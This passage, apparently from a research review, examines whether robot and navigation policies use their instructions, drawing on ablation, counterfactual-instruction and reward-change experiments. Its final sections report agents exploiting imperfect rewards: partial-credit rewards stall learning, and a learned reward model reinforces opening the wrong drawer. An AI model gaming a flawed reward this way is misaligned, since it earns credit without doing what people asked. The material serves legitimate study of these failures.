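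The RoboCasa experiment used 24 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the ordinary one in 47.8%. With 1,200 attempts per model, the 3.2-point gap could be chance. The model without instructions did better in ten of the 24 tasks, but in the four that start with an object on a plate, it averaged 42% against the ordinary model's 58.5%. For moving an object from a plate to a bowl, it succeeded in 26% of attempts against 60%. With 50 attempts per task, any single difference could be partly luck, but the instructions may well have mattered in a few tasks and hardly at all in the rest.

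On LIBERO, Lian and colleagues trained one model on all four sets of tasks. Without instructions, it came close to the ordinary model on three of them: 90.2% against 97.8% on Spatial, 99.6% against 98.8% on Object, and 86.0% against 92.0% on Long. On Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8% against 97.4%. The scene entropies of the four sets predict this pattern.

The ordinary model must have used its instructions on Goal, because no policy can reach 97% there from the scene alone. It had therefore learned to use at least those ten instructions. This experiment cannot show whether the same model also used its instructions on Object, where it did not need them.

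For the third comparison, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of recordings from real robots and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different. The model without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13 and the ordinary model 0.08. They call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 50% higher. In the simulation, the model without instructions succeeded in almost no attempts, while the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2%.

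Lian and colleagues regard this as their key evidence that a policy can fit its training data using images alone and then fail in a new setting. The result does show this, but it also counts against the idea that ordinary training on these recordings produces a policy that ignores language, since the policy trained with instructions did far better in the new setting. The near-zero score is puzzling, because each of the four test tasks involves just two objects, such as a carrot and a plate. A capable robot that lacked only the instruction should sometimes have picked the right task. Perhaps training without instructions also weakened the model's ability to recognise or handle objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

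This would have been hard to predict from the losses. Abi Raad and colleagues had also noticed with SIMA that, beyond the most basic skills, how well an agent predicted recorded human actions was at best weakly related to how well it played.

### Silencing a finished robot

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran their version of the test on three published models without further training. The models had already been trained on LIBERO with instructions, and the researchers removed the instruction when the robot was about to act. OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and, before LIBERO, was trained on a large shared collection of robot recordings. π0 has 3 billion parameters. π0.5 is a later version of π0 whose earlier training mixed robot data with other material.

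The three perform almost equally well with instructions. The table shows how they perform without them, alongside the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions and the best result any policy could achieve by sight alone. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| LIBERO set | Best possible without the instruction | Trained without it (Lian and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed |
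|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 68.2 | 28.0 |
| Object | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Long | 90 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 15.6 |
| Average | 75 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 18.5 |
| Average with the instruction | | 96.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 94.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost exactly like a model that never had instructions. Removing the instruction lowers its score on Object by 0.2 points. At the other extreme, π0 loses three quarters of its successes on Object, even though the scene alone determines the task.

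The training scenes cannot explain this spread, because all three models learned LIBERO from the same tasks. The cause must lie in the models or in how their developers trained them, but the models differ in several ways at once. OpenVLA-OFT is more than twice as large as π0, is built on a different image-and-text model, and predicts each stretch of movement directly, whereas π0 and π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them into a movement step by step. Fang and colleagues conclude that reliance on the scene comes in degrees and that architecture, training and the way a model produces actions all influence it. The table supports only the first conclusion, and three models are too few to show which influence matters most.

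π0 and π0.5 are the closest pair. Without instructions, π0.5 keeps 51.7% and π0 only 18.5%, which is surprising because π0.5's broader training might be expected to tie it more closely to language. Either π0 depends more on its instructions, or it handles a missing one worse.

The Goal column helps to decide between these. When a robot completes one of the ten tasks without knowing which was requested, it will have completed the right one about a tenth of the time. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score about 10%, so they must have completed some task in nearly every episode. π0 scores 3.4%, which implies that it completed a task in only about a third of its episodes, assuming one task per episode, and finished nothing in the rest. Removing the instruction therefore mostly stopped π0 from working, rather than making it fall back on a habit.

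π0's low score is therefore not proof that it understands instructions. When Fang and colleagues gave the models new instructions in familiar scenes, π0 completed the requested task slightly less often than π0.5 did.

### Two tests under one name

Researchers call both procedures removing the instruction, or *instruction ablation*, but they test different things. Training an agent without instructions tests whether the benchmark requires language. If such an agent scores 99.6% on Object, then Object does not require language, and no score on it can prove that an agent reads its instructions. Removing the instruction from a trained agent tests whether that agent still performs without it.

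As in the cooking games, if an agent retrained without instructions scores the same as the ordinary agent, this shows only that the agent did not need its instructions to earn that score. Such results are often mistaken for evidence that the ordinary agent ignores its instructions.

A poor result can also mislead. The agent without language may have failed because it was badly trained, or because the task was beyond any agent of its kind, as in ALFRED. In Room-to-Room, changing only the training method changed the results. A low score from one attempt therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, though a high score proves there is one.

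Removing the instruction after training takes little compute, and it works on published models that only their developers could afford to retrain. Its main weakness is that the agent never encountered a missing instruction in training. A large drop in score may mean that the agent was using the instruction, or only that the empty input disrupted it, as seems to have happened with π0. A score that stays high is easier to interpret, but an agent that performs its usual task without an instruction may still follow instructions when it gets them. OpenVLA-OFT still scores 98.2% on Object without instructions, and the same trained model scores 97.9% on Goal with them, so it had learned to respond to some instructions.

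Watching what the agent does is more informative than looking at its score alone. Fang and colleagues recorded where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 attempts at tasks from one group. Without an instruction, most grasps still fell around the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene. This points to a habit, since a confused robot would have grasped at nothing in particular.

Running both tests on the same model would show more than either test alone. If a model does well both when trained without instructions and when they are removed after training, the scene contains enough information for the task and the model can use it. If it does well in the first test but badly in the second, it has come to depend on an instruction that the task doesn't require. A comparison of π0 with the model of Lian and colleagues suggests this second pattern, but the comparison is rough because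 the models differ and neither team ran both tests on either one for LIBERO's original tasks.

Sometimes omitting the instruction during training would make the test fairer, because a missing instruction would no longer be unusual. But it can also change the policy being tested. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way for another purpose, and it came to rely far more on the scene. On one group of new instructions, its gripper touched the named object in 9.5% of attempts, down from 39.3%.

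## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the scene

A robot that does its usual task without an instruction may still obey a request for something else. To test this, researchers keep the scene the same and give a *counterfactual instruction*, a different request that the robot could carry out there. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up the bowl on a table, and someone asks for the mug beside it. If the robot reaches for the mug but drops it, it has a grasping problem. If it smoothly picks up the bowl, the request had too little influence on its choice. Removing the instruction distinguishes these faults less clearly, because no right answer is then available for comparison.

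The robot policies in these experiments learned mainly by imitation, so their mistakes are not evidence that reward taught them to ignore instructions.

### The old task instead of the new one

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual") by writing 50 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. The tasks form four suites:

- **Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were previously only part of the background.
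- **Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- **Long** (10 tasks) gives instructions with several steps and new targets.
- **OOD**, short for "out of distribution" (15 tasks), asks for objects that were absent from the LIBERO demonstrations.

Each model attempted each task 50 times. The *grounding rate* is the share of attempts in which the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, and the *success rate* is the share in which the robot completed the task. Fang and colleagues also calculated both rates for the task that the robot originally learned in that scene. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites.

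| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

With its usual instructions, π0.5 completes 96.9% of LIBERO tasks. When the instruction changed but the scene stayed the same, it completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the original task in 60.9%. Assuming it never completed both in one attempt, it did the original task in about 70% of the attempts where it failed the requested one. Many of these are *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object that the instruction did not name.

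The averages combine suites with very different results. X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, completed the requested task in 47.6% of attempts on the Long suite and the old task in 9.1%. On Object, it never completed the requested task and completed the old one half the time.

Maps of where π0.5 closed its gripper show that its grasps clustered tightly around the usual object under the usual instruction, but were spread between that object and the requested one under a new instruction. The new instruction therefore shifted its grasps towards the right object, but often not far enough to reach it.

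Fang and colleagues then removed the usual object from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same new instructions. Average success over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20% to 40%, and success for π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots could therefore perform many of the movements they had failed to make before. But a robot that ignores the words and picks among the visible objects will also do better with one fewer wrong object, so the improvement does not prove that the robots understood the request any better.

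In tests on a real robot arm, the researchers made one task in each scene much more common in the training data than the others. For example, π0.5 trained on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and on one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left cup, it picked up the middle one in 8 of 10 trials. When asked for the right-hand cup, it took the middle one in 7 trials and the correct one in the other 3. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it chose the wrong can in only 1 of 20 trials of the two rarer requests. The robot seems to have defaulted to the common task more often when the objects looked the same, though the number of trials is small.

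Habits also affected the order and number of steps in a task. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, π0.5 often started with the apple even when the instruction reversed the order. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, π0.5 often added the banana too.

### Scoring the choice separately from the movement

RoboFollow, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, divides a task into up to three stages, such as selecting an object, moving it and finishing properly, and gives two scores. The *intent score* gives credit for attempting what the instruction says at each stage, even if the grasp fails. The *execution score* gives credit for physically completing the stage. Together, the scores distinguish a robot that chooses the right object but drops it from one that handles the wrong object perfectly.

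RoboFollow's training scenes have high scene entropy, meaning each scene is paired with many different requests, so a policy has to use the instruction to do well even in training. The benchmark then changes the layout and the instruction separately. In its first group of tasks, Scene 1, several similar blocks lie among coloured balls and cylinders, and the robot has to find a block by its position.

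| Level | Layout | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | As in training | As in training | "The block to the right of the red ball" |
| L1 | Objects exchanged | As in training | The same words, after the red and green balls swap places |
| L2 | As in training | New combination of familiar words | "The block to the left of the red cylinder", which is the same block as at L0 |
| L3 | Objects exchanged | New combination of familiar words | "The block to the right of the green ball", after a swap |

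Only L2 keeps the scene and changes the instruction. L1 keeps the instruction and changes the scene, which shows whether the robot has connected the words to the objects or to places on the table. Scene 2 uses the same four levels but describes objects by properties such as colour, shape and size. The table gives intent scores in per cent, including those of π0.5 with an empty instruction.

| Scene and policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
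|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1, π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Scene 1, π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Scene 1, π0.5 with empty instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Scene 2, π0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Scene 2, π0.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Scene 2, π0.5 with empty instruction | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where π0's score fell from 98.2% at L0 to zero when the objects exchanged places. Scene 1 has 16 training tasks in a single layout, so π0 must have used its instructions to score so well at L0. It had probably learned each instruction as a label for a place, like a robot that takes "red drawer" to mean "pull on the left".

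The empty-instruction control confirms that the scene alone is not enough to identify the task. In Scene 1 at L0, π0.5 completed 6.3% of tasks without an instruction, the rate a robot would achieve by doing the same one of the 16 tasks every time. Averaged over every scene and level, its intent score was 12.3% without an instruction and 55.7% with one.

The control also helps in judging the harder levels. At L2 in Scene 2, for example, "red cube" might replace the "rightmost cube" used in the training instruction. The target and movement stay the same, and both "red" and "cube" appeared in other training instructions, but π0.5 scored 32.4%, only about nine points more than with no instruction.

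π0.5 averaged 55.7% on intent and 53.0% on execution, so it lost far more by attempting the wrong thing than by handling objects badly. At L1 in Scene 2, ACoT-VLA, another of the nine models tested, scored 76.3% on intent but 53.4% on execution, so poor handling accounted for much more of its loss. A plain success rate would not have separated the two kinds of failure.

OpenVLA-OFT never learned the training tasks. It scored only 9.8% for intent at L0 in Scene 1, and it averaged less over the whole benchmark than π0.5 did with an empty instruction. Its failures at the harder levels, L1 to L3, therefore provide no separate evidence about how it responds to new requests.

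### Counting every grasp, right or wrong

A simpler measure looks directly for a generic grasping subroutine. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker in front of a simulated robot arm. Every instruction had the form "grasp the" followed by the name of an object. Three measures described the result:

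- *Success* means that the robot holds the requested object at the end.
- *Grasp-anything* means that it grasped at least one object at some point, whether or not it was the right one.
- *Reach* means that the gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object.

A robot that grasps whatever is nearest would score high on grasp-anything and much lower on success. If there are five objects and the robot ignores the instruction, about one grasp in five should be correct.

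The researchers varied how far each object could move from its usual place during both training and testing. In another test, each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during testing, so the robot had seen every object and every region, but not in those combinations. The table gives percentages over 100 attempts by SmolVLA, a model with 0.45 billion parameters.

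| Where the objects appeared | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region each, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| One region each, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| One region each, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm area | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Three small regions each, familiar combinations | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Three small regions each, new combinations | 0 | 31 | 2 |

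The last two rows contain the best evidence. In new combinations, the robot grasped something in 31 attempts but never finished with the requested object. If it had ignored the instruction and grasped at random, it should have picked the right object about six times. More likely, it responded to the object's name by going to one of the three regions where that object used to be, which would also explain why it almost never ended near the object. SmolVLA had learned a grasp that works on many objects, but the instruction still affected where it used the grasp.

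Emukpere and colleagues conclude that, in general, the robots kept their manipulation skills but increasingly failed to select the right object. Their other results support this less well. With regions of 12 × 16 cm, the gripper always ended near the requested object but held it in only 41% of attempts, so the main problem there was grasping.

When objects could be anywhere, the robot was poor at grasping them. A version of SmolVLA trained with a single object on the table succeeded in 15% of attempts and grasped the object at some point in 24%. With two objects, the robot grasped either of them in only 4% of attempts. Having to choose an object seems to have prevented the robot from learning the movement well, because if it had only ignored the name, it would have grasped something about as often as it did with one object.

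### Meaningless instructions and new wordings

*LIBERO-PRO* made the most extreme change by replacing the instruction with random letters, which barely affected how a robot fetched salad dressing. When a can of alphabet soup stood in the dressing's place, the robot took the soup, even though the instruction still named the dressing.

The researchers interpret this as a failure to understand language, but nonsense instructions are a weak test of that. No action is correct for a nonsense instruction, so carrying on with the usual task may be a reasonable default. The salad dressing task also belongs to the LIBERO set in which every scene has only one task, so the robot never needed the instruction to identify it. A meaningful request for another object would be a stronger test than random letters because it conflicts with the usual task.

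*LIBERO-PRO* also includes such requests. In one example, a robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked it to do both. Across the benchmark, success fell to nearly zero for many combinations of model and changed task, though some models still succeeded some of the time. In a later run over three of the benchmark's sets, Zhang and colleagues measured 29.6% success on changed tasks for π0.5 and 9.7% for OpenVLA-OFT.

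Rewording an instruction without changing the request is a different test, because a robot that ignores language will pass it. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues varied seven features of LIBERO tasks, including the camera position, the lighting and the instruction. According to the supplement to the published version, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), a language model rewrote the instructions. Fei and colleagues found that most models were insensitive to changes in language, and concluded from further experiments that models often ignore instructions completely.

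Their results for separate task sets suggest more narrowly that OpenVLA-OFT was insensitive to wording mainly where it did not need the instruction. With reworded instructions, it succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on Object, where each scene reveals its task. On Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, rewording reduced its success rate from 97.9% to 53.2%. That is still far above the 10% that a robot could achieve there without language, so the model followed many of the reworded instructions.

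Newer models do better on reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on them for a model that also predicts how the scene will change. If the four task sets count about equally, a policy that ignored language could reach at most about 75%, so this model must have used many of its instructions. The score doesn't show what the model would do if the instruction asked for a different task.

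### When the instruction recalls an old location

In LIBERO-CF, robots seem to look at the scene and ignore the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, in which Zhang and colleagues study where six robot models first close their grippers, identifies almost the opposite fault, which they call the *instruction shortcut*. The instruction leads the robot to where an object used to be, even though the camera shows the object somewhere else. In the *scene shortcut*, by contrast, the robot goes to the scene's usual target despite the new request.

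To tell these apart, the researchers needed three different places in one scene: the usual target, the place where the requested object had been in training, and the requested object's current position. They found five such combinations of scene and request. Each instruction used the training wording for the requested object, but in a scene normally paired with another task. The table shows how often each model first closed its gripper at each place.

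| Model | Attempts | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Almost none of the attempts reached the requested object, so counting only successes would have made all six models look equally bad. But changing the instruction had no effect on where OpenVLA-OFT or TurboVLA went, while the instruction almost completely determined where π0 went.

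LIBERO-CF cannot always distinguish the two shortcuts, because the tasks in LIBERO's Object set place their targets in only two positions. If the requested object and the scene's usual target had the same position in training, both shortcuts send the robot to the usual target, and LIBERO-CF counts the attempt as the old task even if the robot was responding to the new words. π0 never went to the usual target when Zhang and colleagues separated the two positions, yet it completed the old task in 45.0% of LIBERO-CF's Object attempts. Many of those attempts were probably instruction shortcuts, so the rate of completing old tasks does not reliably measure how often a robot ignores instructions.

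Zhang and colleagues also kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. The five models other than π0.5 went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts and never to the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 attempts but reached the moved object in 42. The model evidently had some way of locating the object, but this did not usually determine where the arm went.

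### Two routes from words to movement

Inside π0.5, words, image patches and movements are represented by lists of numbers called tokens. The network updates each token with information from other tokens, a process called attention. The instruction can affect the robot's movements by two routes:

1. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens take in information from the words, and action tokens then take in information from the image. This can connect a name to the object's current position.
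2. In the *direct pathway*, action tokens take in information from the words without going through the image.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn while leaving the camera images and the instruction unchanged. The table gives the results for π0.5 over 200 attempts in which the requested object had moved.

| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
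|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues did not count reaches to the object in two of the five tasks. In those tasks, the object had moved to a place where other training tasks kept their targets, so the robot might have gone there because of that training. This excluded 14 reaches with nothing blocked and 40 with the direct pathway blocked, which is why the robot could complete more tasks than it had counted reaches.

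Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the counted reaches, so π0.5 had been using the object's current position in those attempts. Blocking the direct pathway, which carried the same instruction, more than doubled the number of these reaches, so this pathway had been pulling the arm towards the old position.

Damaging a network can make it fail for many reasons, so the lost reaches alone would be weak evidence. But when the researchers blocked the grounding pathway and left the objects in their original places, π0.5 still reached the requested object in 213 of 250 attempts, so the arm could still move purposefully. General damage also cannot easily explain why blocking the direct pathway improved performance. Blocking that pathway barely affected the original tasks, in which π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

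In another test, the researchers used a scene where the instruction asked for orange juice, but they gave the action tokens the instruction for a different object and gave the image tokens no instruction. All 50 attempts went to the place where that different object had been in training. When neither set of tokens received an instruction, 30 attempts went there. The direct pathway from the instruction to the action tokens can therefore carry a particular remembered destination.

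The diagnosis does not apply to every model. In the main test of π0, blocking either route alone produced no counted reaches. After an object moved, attention from its name to its image was about six times the average for the image in π0.5, but slightly below average in π0. π0 seems to have had little information about the object's current position for the direct pathway to override, so the two models can return to the old location for different reasons.

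### Are the robots unable to do the new task?

In LIBERO-CF, a new request may require a movement the robot never learned. On the Spatial suite, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts but completed the task in 34.4%, so about half of those contacts did not lead to success. The grounding rate does not count these failures as wrong choices, and the test with the familiar object removed shows that the robot could make many of the movements.

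RoboFollow controls for movement more closely by using only instructions for actions that appear in its demonstrations. In the red-cube example, even the target's position stays the same. Zhang and colleagues record the gripper's first closure, so a dropped object does not affect the result. Reaching a new place is a skill too, but blocking the direct pathway made π0.5 reach more of the moved objects without teaching it any new movement, so lack of skill cannot explain why it had missed those additional objects before.

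Unfamiliar wording is another possible cause. Emukpere and colleagues rule it out by using one sentence form and only names that appeared in training. RoboFollow's L1 and the six-model comparison also reuse training instructions. L2 deliberately changes the wording, and some changes require more than recombining familiar words. In one task, "avoid passing over the red slab" becomes "pass over the green slab", which describes the same route only because the benchmark pairs the two slabs. Failures at L2 thus show that a robot handles new descriptions badly, but not that it ignores language.

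### Could fine-tuning have caused the failures?

Developers usually train a model on a large collection of robot recordings and then *fine-tune* it, continuing its training on a smaller set for particular tasks. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations per task, and the main π0.5 experiments with real robots used 20 for the common task. Such narrow training could teach the model new fixed habits. None of these studies rules that out by comparing the same model's choices on its new tasks before and after fine-tuning.

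More data of the same kind does not appear to solve the problem. Guo and colleagues increased the demonstrations for Scene 2 from 25 to 50 per task. π0.5's intent score rose at every level, but the gap between L0 and L2 stayed at about 55 points. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised π0.5's L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but hardly changed its L2 score. When objects could be anywhere, Emukpere and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000, and SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1%.

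Some differences between models exist before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared π0 and π0.5, which share an underlying image-and-text model and were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, the names in π0.5 already attended strongly to moved objects, while those in π0 did not. The earlier robot training must have contributed to this difference, but the comparison does not show which part of that training mattered.

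The image-and-text model may also have been weak from the start. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in Scene 2. The original model answered one correctly, the robot model built on it answered two, and the version fine-tuned on the benchmark answered three. On these questions, at least, robot training did not destroy an ability the original model had. But a model that answers poorly may still be able to find an object when it acts. After fine-tuning on the full benchmark, π0.5 scored 100% for intent at L0 in Scene 2.

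A small test on a real robot shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Guo and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. But the two sets of instructions had different proportions of picking and stacking tasks, and 4 of the 6 successes came from one instruction, "pick up the blue cube".

RoboFollow does not test the most relevant variation, which is changing the training layouts. Its fine-tuning controls change only the number of demonstrations, the wordings and the length of training. More examples of the same layouts leave each instruction tied to the same places, so a robot can still treat the words as labels for those places.

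## Experiments that change the reward

The robots in the previous experiments learned mainly from demonstrations. To test whether reward can cause similar mistakes, researchers keep the task, the starting policy and the learning algorithm the same and change only how they score the agent. If the resulting agents behave differently, the reward is the likely cause.

### Rewarding the destination or the route

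An early comparison of this kind used Room-to-Room, a test in which an agent is given written directions through a real home. In *Stay on the Path* (2019), Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues pointed out that every route in the test is the shortest way to its destination, so an agent that heads straight for the goal seems to follow the directions whether or not it has read them. The researchers built a harder test, Room-for-Room, by joining pairs of routes where one ends near the start of the other. The joined routes average about 20 metres, but the destination is only about 10 metres from the start.

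They also needed a measure of how closely an agent kept to its route. Their *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS) multiplies two numbers, one for how much of the described route the agent covered and one for whether it walked a suitable distance. Suppose the directions lead from the hall through the kitchen and the dining room to the study. Each room is 4 metres from the next, and a door also leads directly from the hall to the study, 4 metres away. An agent takes the direct door. With a distance threshold of 3 metres, its score works out as follows:

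1. Each room on the described route earns e^(−d/3), where d is its distance in metres from the nearest point on the agent's path. The hall and the study earn 1 each. The kitchen and the dining room are 4 metres away and earn 0.26 each, so the average coverage is 0.63.
2. An agent that covers 63% of a 12-metre route should have walked about 7.6 metres.
3. It walked 4 metres, so its length score is 7.6 / (7.6 + 3.6) = 0.68.
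4. The CLS is 0.63 × 0.68 = 0.43.

The older standard measure, success weighted by path length, gives full marks to the shortest path that reaches the goal. The two measures disagree about which path is best:

| Path | Success weighted by path length | CLS |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the door to the study | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| The full described route | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| The described route, stopping in the dining room | 0.00 | 0.69 |

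Jain and colleagues trained one agent on a goal reward and another on a fidelity reward. The goal reward gives the agent a point for every metre it moves closer to the destination, subtracts a point for every metre it moves away, and adds 1 if it stops close enough. In the example, the direct path earns 4 + 1 = 5. The described route loses 4 points on the way to the kitchen, so it earns −4 + 8 + 1 = 5, or less if later rewards count for less. The agent gets the fidelity reward only at the end, and it equals the 1 for stopping close enough plus the CLS. The direct path earns 1.43 and the described route earns 2. An agent trained on the goal reward therefore benefits only from the words that help it find the destination.

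Both agents first learned by imitating demonstrations, and training gradually shifted to reward. The researchers then tested them in new houses with the full directions, with only the last five tokens (words and punctuation marks), and with no directions. All figures are percentages.

| Agent and directions | Reached the destination | CLS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, full directions | 28.6 | 20.4 |
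| Goal reward, last five tokens | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| Goal reward, none | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| Fidelity reward, full directions | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Fidelity reward, last five tokens | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Fidelity reward, none | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| Random walk | 13.8 | 22.3 |

Without directions, the fidelity-trained agent's CLS fell by 11.6 points and the goal-trained agent's by only 3. Jain and colleagues conclude that the goal-trained agent did not rely much on its instructions, but this holds only for following the route. The agent reached the destination a third less often without directions, so it had learned to use the part of the instruction that earned reward.

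The goal-trained agent followed the route less closely than a random walk did, probably because it wandered for 32.5 metres on average. Even without directions, the fidelity-trained agent scored 5.6 points higher than the goal-trained agent and walked about 11 metres less, so reading the directions does not explain all of its lead.

On the original Room-to-Room routes in new houses, the two agents reached the destination equally often, and their CLS differed by only 3.5 points. Changing the reward thus made a large difference only where the two rewards favoured different paths. The fidelity reward came at the end and the other reward at every step, but spreading the fidelity reward over the steps made no noticeable difference.

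### Learning the reward from examples

Jain and colleagues could calculate fidelity because they had the correct route for every instruction. No such formula exists for most requests, so developers use a reward model. Bahdanau and colleagues trained one for their block-moving agent on pairs of an instruction and an arrangement that satisfied it, with arrangements that the agent produced during its own training as counterexamples. The agent earned a reward whenever the model assigned a match a probability above 50%.

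As the agent improves, more of its arrangements are correct, but the reward model still trains on them as counterexamples. The researchers therefore ranked the agent's arrangements by the model's score and discarded the top 75% as possible successes. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first, then got worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

With the learned reward, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned faster than it did with the hand-written reward. With the hand-written reward, it reached 99.9% only when the researchers also trained it to predict rewards. Yet early in training, between 20% and 50% of the learned rewards went to arrangements that did not match the instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistaken rewards helped, because they gave the agent something to learn from before it could complete a task.

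False positives are therefore not always harmful. Here they faded, perhaps because the reward model kept training on the agent's behavior, so an arrangement that wrongly earned reward could later become a counterexample. A reward model that is fixed while the agent trains can't be corrected this way. The reward model also had plenty of correct examples. With 8,000 of them the agent reached only 60% success, and the best results took more than 100,000.

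### Rewards for a partial match

An instruction like "cut down the tree" specifies an action and an object, and an agent may get only one of them right. Reward models usually give such an attempt a middling score rather than zero. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied this effect in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player may have to fetch a key before opening a door. They took instructions for three rooms from game forums and gave the agent extra reward for carrying them out.

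To separate partial credit from other flaws in a reward model, they also used a program that compared the agent's moves with correct sequences, then loosened the program's rules step by step. The learning score below is the number of wins during training divided by the number of episodes, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

| Extra reward for following instructions | Learning score | Training runs that reached the goal |
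|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Half reward for partial matches as well | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Scores from a trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

When the reward did not depend on the order of the instructions, the agent kept trying to carry out the last one, which was to walk left to the door. The door was close to where the agent started, but the agent had no key.

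Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation of why partial credit slows learning. In their analysis, the pull towards completing the task is proportional to the return from completing it minus the return from a partial match. If completion earns 5, raising the return from a partial match from 1 to 4 cuts the difference from 4 to 1, making the pull a quarter as strong. Completion earns the most in both cases, so the best policy is the same and the agent should find it eventually, but many of their agents did not find it in 20 million frames of play.

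Each room had one fixed set of instructions, so this experiment does not test reading. The comparison also depends on how well the agent explores. All the agents in the table received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which made them good explorers. An agent without that bonus never finished a room on its own, but succeeded in every run once it received the extra reward for full matches. In the easiest room, even good explorers learned faster with language rewards.

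### A reward model that accepts the wrong drawer

Partial credit made Huang's agents fail more often, which would be visible in their success rate. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that is harder to detect because success and a particular kind of failure rise together.

The simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at its task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Of the starting policy's attempts, 17.2% succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. In most of the others, the robot accomplished little.

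The main reward model, Robometer, receives eight camera frames of an attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. A second model, RoboReward-8B, rates the attempt from 1 to 5. As a control, Luo and colleagues used a ground-truth reward, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer was open. Every training run had the same starting policy and the same 5,040 practice attempts. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts.

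| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise under the ground-truth reward is well within its margin of error of 3.6 points. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Three more runs with each of these two rewards confirmed the difference. Since only the reward changed, this is strong evidence that the reward caused the extra failures.

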